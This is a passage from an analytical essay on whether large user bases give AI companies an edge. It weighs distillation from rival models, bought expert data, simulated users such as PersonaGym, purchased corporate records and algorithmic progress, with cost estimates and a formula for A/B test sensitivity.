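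Kimi did worst, relative to the leaders, on exam questions (37% against 68%) and on scientific research done by an agent (34% against 63%). Very few chatbot conversations would teach a model to do either, so chips, money and access to experts seem likelier causes than a shortage of users.

Moonshot also improved its model quickly without training a new one from scratch. Franzen describes K3.1 Pro as a further post-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out only in July. A rival with more user logs should have its biggest advantage in post-training, but Moonshot made large gains there in three months without ChatGPT's logs.

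### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is the cheapest way to catch up, and the companies that complain about it have the most to lose. From the New World mentions that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of it in a congressional report, and Anthropic has made similar accusations. Accusers usually see only suspicious accounts and similar answers, so their accusations are weak evidence about how much copying helped a model. The clearest case is still xAI, given Musk's admission about Grok.

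A developer can buy training answers from another company's model fairly cheaply. DeepSeek R1 answered 83,054 WildChat requests for Olmo 3. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both charge $40 per million output tokens, so if each answer took 5,000 tokens, having either model answer the same requests would cost roughly $17,000. Answers for all 2.27 million examples in Olmo 3's mix would cost around $450,000, about as much as one of the smaller contracts for human preference data.

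The leading companies' terms forbid using their models' answers to train competing models, and the companies can block accounts that seem to be doing so. They can also hide a model's reasoning, so that a copier sees the final answer to a hard problem but not how the model reached it. Copying is hard to detect when the copier spreads its requests over many accounts or gets the answers from a product that resells the model.

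What a copier gets from distillation depends on the prompts it sends. If it doesn't know that shop owners' order files have missing dates, it won't ask for a script that handles them, and it won't see how well the stronger model does. So distillation replaces the answers in a company's logs far more easily than the prompts. It also replaces part of the users' reactions, because a copier can run its own model and have the stronger one grade the attempts, which gives it feedback on its own model's outputs (on-policy data).

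Distillation transfers some abilities poorly. A model that imitates a bigger model's answers learns their form quickly, but each answer contains only a little of the knowledge that the bigger model picked up in pretraining. This may be one reason open models do so much worse on exam questions than on public programming tests, but that is a guess, because nobody outside the companies knows which open models relied on distillation.

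Distillation also can't take a company past the model it copies. It may help explain how Moonshot and DeepSeek stay within months of the leaders, but not how Anthropic became a leader with a small share of the users.

### Paid experts and purpose-built tasks

Anthropic and its rivals can buy data that their users don't supply. The most useful figure for this market is DePue's estimate of $7 billion a year, which excludes the labs' spending on their own staff. DePue also says, in a passage quoted by MBI Deep Dives, that hired experts already supply a large fraction of the hard tasks for reinforcement learning. If ten companies accounted for most of the spending, each would pay several hundred million dollars a year. That is far too much for a startup but within reach of any lab that has raised billions.

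Data bought from experts has two advantages over user logs. The developer chooses the subject, so it can buy 5,000 problems in tax law even if few tax lawyers use its product, and the expert can supply a way to check the answer with each question. Almost anyone can buy this kind of data. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter, worked with 14 specialist data suppliers to make the tasks for its GDPx test.

Meta already had a billion people using its assistant when it bought 49% of Scale AI, a company that organizes human labelling and expert work. It evidently thought it needed something its own users weren't giving it. Its models have not caught up with the leaders since, so neither having many users nor buying expert data is sufficient.

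Companies can create purpose-built tasks without involving many people. Cursor increased its synthetic programming tasks 25-fold for Composer 2.5, and DePue cites the dataset Anthropic built by scanning books as an example of a lab making its own data. But as with any commissioned dataset, a company gets only the problems it thought to include.

Experts are a good substitute for users in well-defined subjects such as mathematics, law or medicine, but a worse one for learning what people want when their requests are unclear. An accountant can write a difficult ledger problem with a correct answer, but would have trouble inventing 100,000 clients who each leave out a different important fact.

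### Simulated users

Developers can try to simulate users. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, built a system called PersonaGym, in which three language models produce conversations. One plays the user, one plays the assistant, and one adds noise such as spelling mistakes.

The system picks a persona from a bank. Each persona is a list of features such as background, habits and preferred format. The system hides some features at random, because a real assistant never knows everything about its user, and turns the rest into instructions for the model that plays the user. Then it takes a question from a public collection of tasks and, half the time, rewrites it in the persona's style. The assistant answers, and the simulated user sends follow-ups until it is satisfied or the conversation reaches a fixed limit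 on rounds.

The conversations are cheap to generate. A five-round conversation in which the models write 10,000 tokens and read 30,000 would cost 16 cents at the prices of GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model. A million conversations, as many as WildChat has, would cost about $160,000. An open model would probably cost less.

The difficulty with simulated users is their faithfulness to real ones. They can sound right, as MemoryBench's did to human judges, but it is much harder to establish whether they want the same things as real users and react in the same way.

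PersonaGym labels an answer a failure if the simulated user follows up and a success if the conversation ends. These labels are accurate in the simulation because the user model is designed to write again only when it is dissatisfied. They would be very unreliable in real logs, where most follow-ups aren't complaints and silence isn't always approval. The simulated feedback is therefore much cleaner than any company collects. That makes it convenient for training, but a model won't learn from it how to interpret real users' ambiguous silences and changes of subject.

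PersonaGym also takes its tasks from public questions, so it can vary how people ask and what style they like, but it can't reveal a kind of request that no public dataset contains.

The way Ma and colleagues used the data may matter more to competition than the data itself. They trained a small model that infers a user's preferences from past conversations and rewrites the user's prompts to match before they reach a large model. This improved results on both simulated and real users' data without changing the large model, so the method also works with closed models. It means that what Hagiu and Wright call within-user learning can happen outside the AI company. Customers whose preferences are stored in a separate program could take them to a rival, so they would have less reason to stay with the assistant that has learned the most about them.

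### Records bought from other companies

AI companies can buy some of the knowledge that DePue thinks models lack. In September 2026 Google proposed to buy the business data of Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier that has been through bankruptcy, reportedly for $10 million. *Customer data for AI use* (Brown, 2026), a post by a technology lawyer, describes such a sale without naming the companies. The airline would first remove identifying details. The data reportedly includes years of internal communications and operational records, and the buyer has said it could help develop products and train AI models.

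Ten million dollars is very little in this market, where the industry's estimated spending of $7 billion a year would cover 700 such purchases. The price might be low because the data isn't worth much, because few companies bid, or because a struggling airline has little left to protect. A healthy airline would want more, since its competitors might end up using a model trained on how it operates.

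Brown illustrates that last danger with an imagined manufacturer that gives an AI supplier 20 years of failure records. Removing names and serial numbers protects individuals, but the supplier's system can still learn that a certain combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history tends to come three weeks before a breakdown. It may then help other manufacturers spot the same pattern. Brown calls this a "knowledge leak", in which competitors get some of the benefit without ever seeing a document.

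A model learns different things from a company's records than from conversations with users. An airline's archive might show what its staff did when a storm closed an airport and how long the delays lasted. A developer could turn that real task and its outcome into an exercise for an agent. But like Meta's private chats, the archive can't replace users' feedback on a model's answers.

Google has a billion people using Gemini and runs the email and documents of many businesses, though its promises and the law limit what it may do with that material. If it is willing to pay for an airline's old messages, its own products probably don't give it all the data it needs. A smaller lab could outbid it for the next set. MBI Deep Dives suggests that the advantage in AI may shift towards whoever owns scarce data. In that case, labs would bid against each other for the data, and most of the gains would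 go to the sellers.

### Better algorithms

Data might not be what separates the leading companies. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. The paper is mainly about how to slow AI development if necessary, but it includes figures that companies normally keep secret. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including some that were the best in the world at the time.

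IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that outsiders had overestimated this number, and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. He admitted that Anthropic can't see their figures. Both men have an interest in this account because it credits Anthropic's researchers, but disclosing the numbers also helps competitors.

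If Kaplan is right, a small user base is not a great handicap, because a clever method works for any company that thinks of it. But the evidence is hard to interpret. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much better models become for the same amount of computing, and better training data raises that number too. A company that improved its models with excellent coding logs would therefore appear to have made algorithmic progress.

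Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before post-training begins, and lower is better. According to Kaplan's examples in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index that Anthropic computes from many tests. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than OpenAI's reasoning model, o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. The gains therefore came from reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training, where users' reactions would matter most.

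User data probably still doesn't explain either case. Anthropic released the three Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025, when it trained on consumer chats only if the user had explicitly agreed. OpenAI could draw on much the same logs for both of its models, but o3 had far more practice on problems with checkable answers. These comparisons are a few years old, and coding agents have since become much more popular, so they can't rule out that user data matters more now.

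The dates when AI progress sped up suggest the same thing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on Epoch's own index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In a LessWrong thread running since 2024, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist attributes the 2024 speedup to OpenAI and finds that Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, when its rate also roughly doubled.

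A believer in the flywheel might point to that date, which is close to Claude Code's breakthrough. Others suppose that coding agents helped by making Anthropic's own engineers faster. But nostalgebraist finds it simpler to suppose that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI and got the same benefit, because OpenAI's similar jump came before coding agents were much use. This explanation fits the sceptics' view that methods spread, though it took more than a year. It fits badly with a flywheel, since the two companies had very different numbers of users but got a one-off doubling of about the same size.

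Jack Morris, an AI researcher whom MBI Deep Dives quotes, would object to separating algorithms from data. He argues that each of AI's four big breakthroughs came from learning to use a new source of data: a large set of labelled photographs, the text of the web, people's judgements of answers, and programs that check whether an answer is right. Users of AI products played some part in only one of these, the judgements. Even there, InstructGPT took most of its prompts from customers but its judgements from contractors. If Morris's history is a guide, new data matters a great deal but has seldom come from users.

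Better algorithms could still depend on usage data indirectly, because a company has to find out which of its ideas work. A live trial on users is one way to do that, and bigger companies can detect smaller improvements. Suppose that a share *p* of replies are complaints and that each of two versions gets *n* replies. By the usual statistical standards, the smallest difference that a trial will reliably detect is about

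2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

With a complaint rate of 17%, as in WildChat, a test that compares two versions on a million replies each can reliably detect a difference of 0.15 percentage points. With 10,000 replies each, the smallest detectable difference is 1.5 points, so a hundredth of the data makes the test a tenth as sensitive. For ordinary chat this hardly matters, because even a service with a hundredth of ChatGPT's traffic gets the two million messages needed for the larger test in a couple of hours. But for a kind of task that accounts for one message in 10,000, ChatGPT would need about eight days to collect that many, and the smaller service would need more than two years.

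Developers don't need such fine measurement to evaluate big changes in method. The step from 130 to 140 on Anthropic's index showed up on tests that use no customers, and a developer can build or buy such tests. Live trials are more useful for small adjustments to a product, such as its tone or when it should ask a question. On rare tasks, a large company can make these adjustments with more confidence.

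McCandlish expects AI systems to do a growing share of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs stay the same size. The most useful record of that work will be the sessions in which a lab's own researchers use its models to run experiments, and the lab owns those sessions outright. How many it collects depends on its staff and chips, not on how many consumers use its products.
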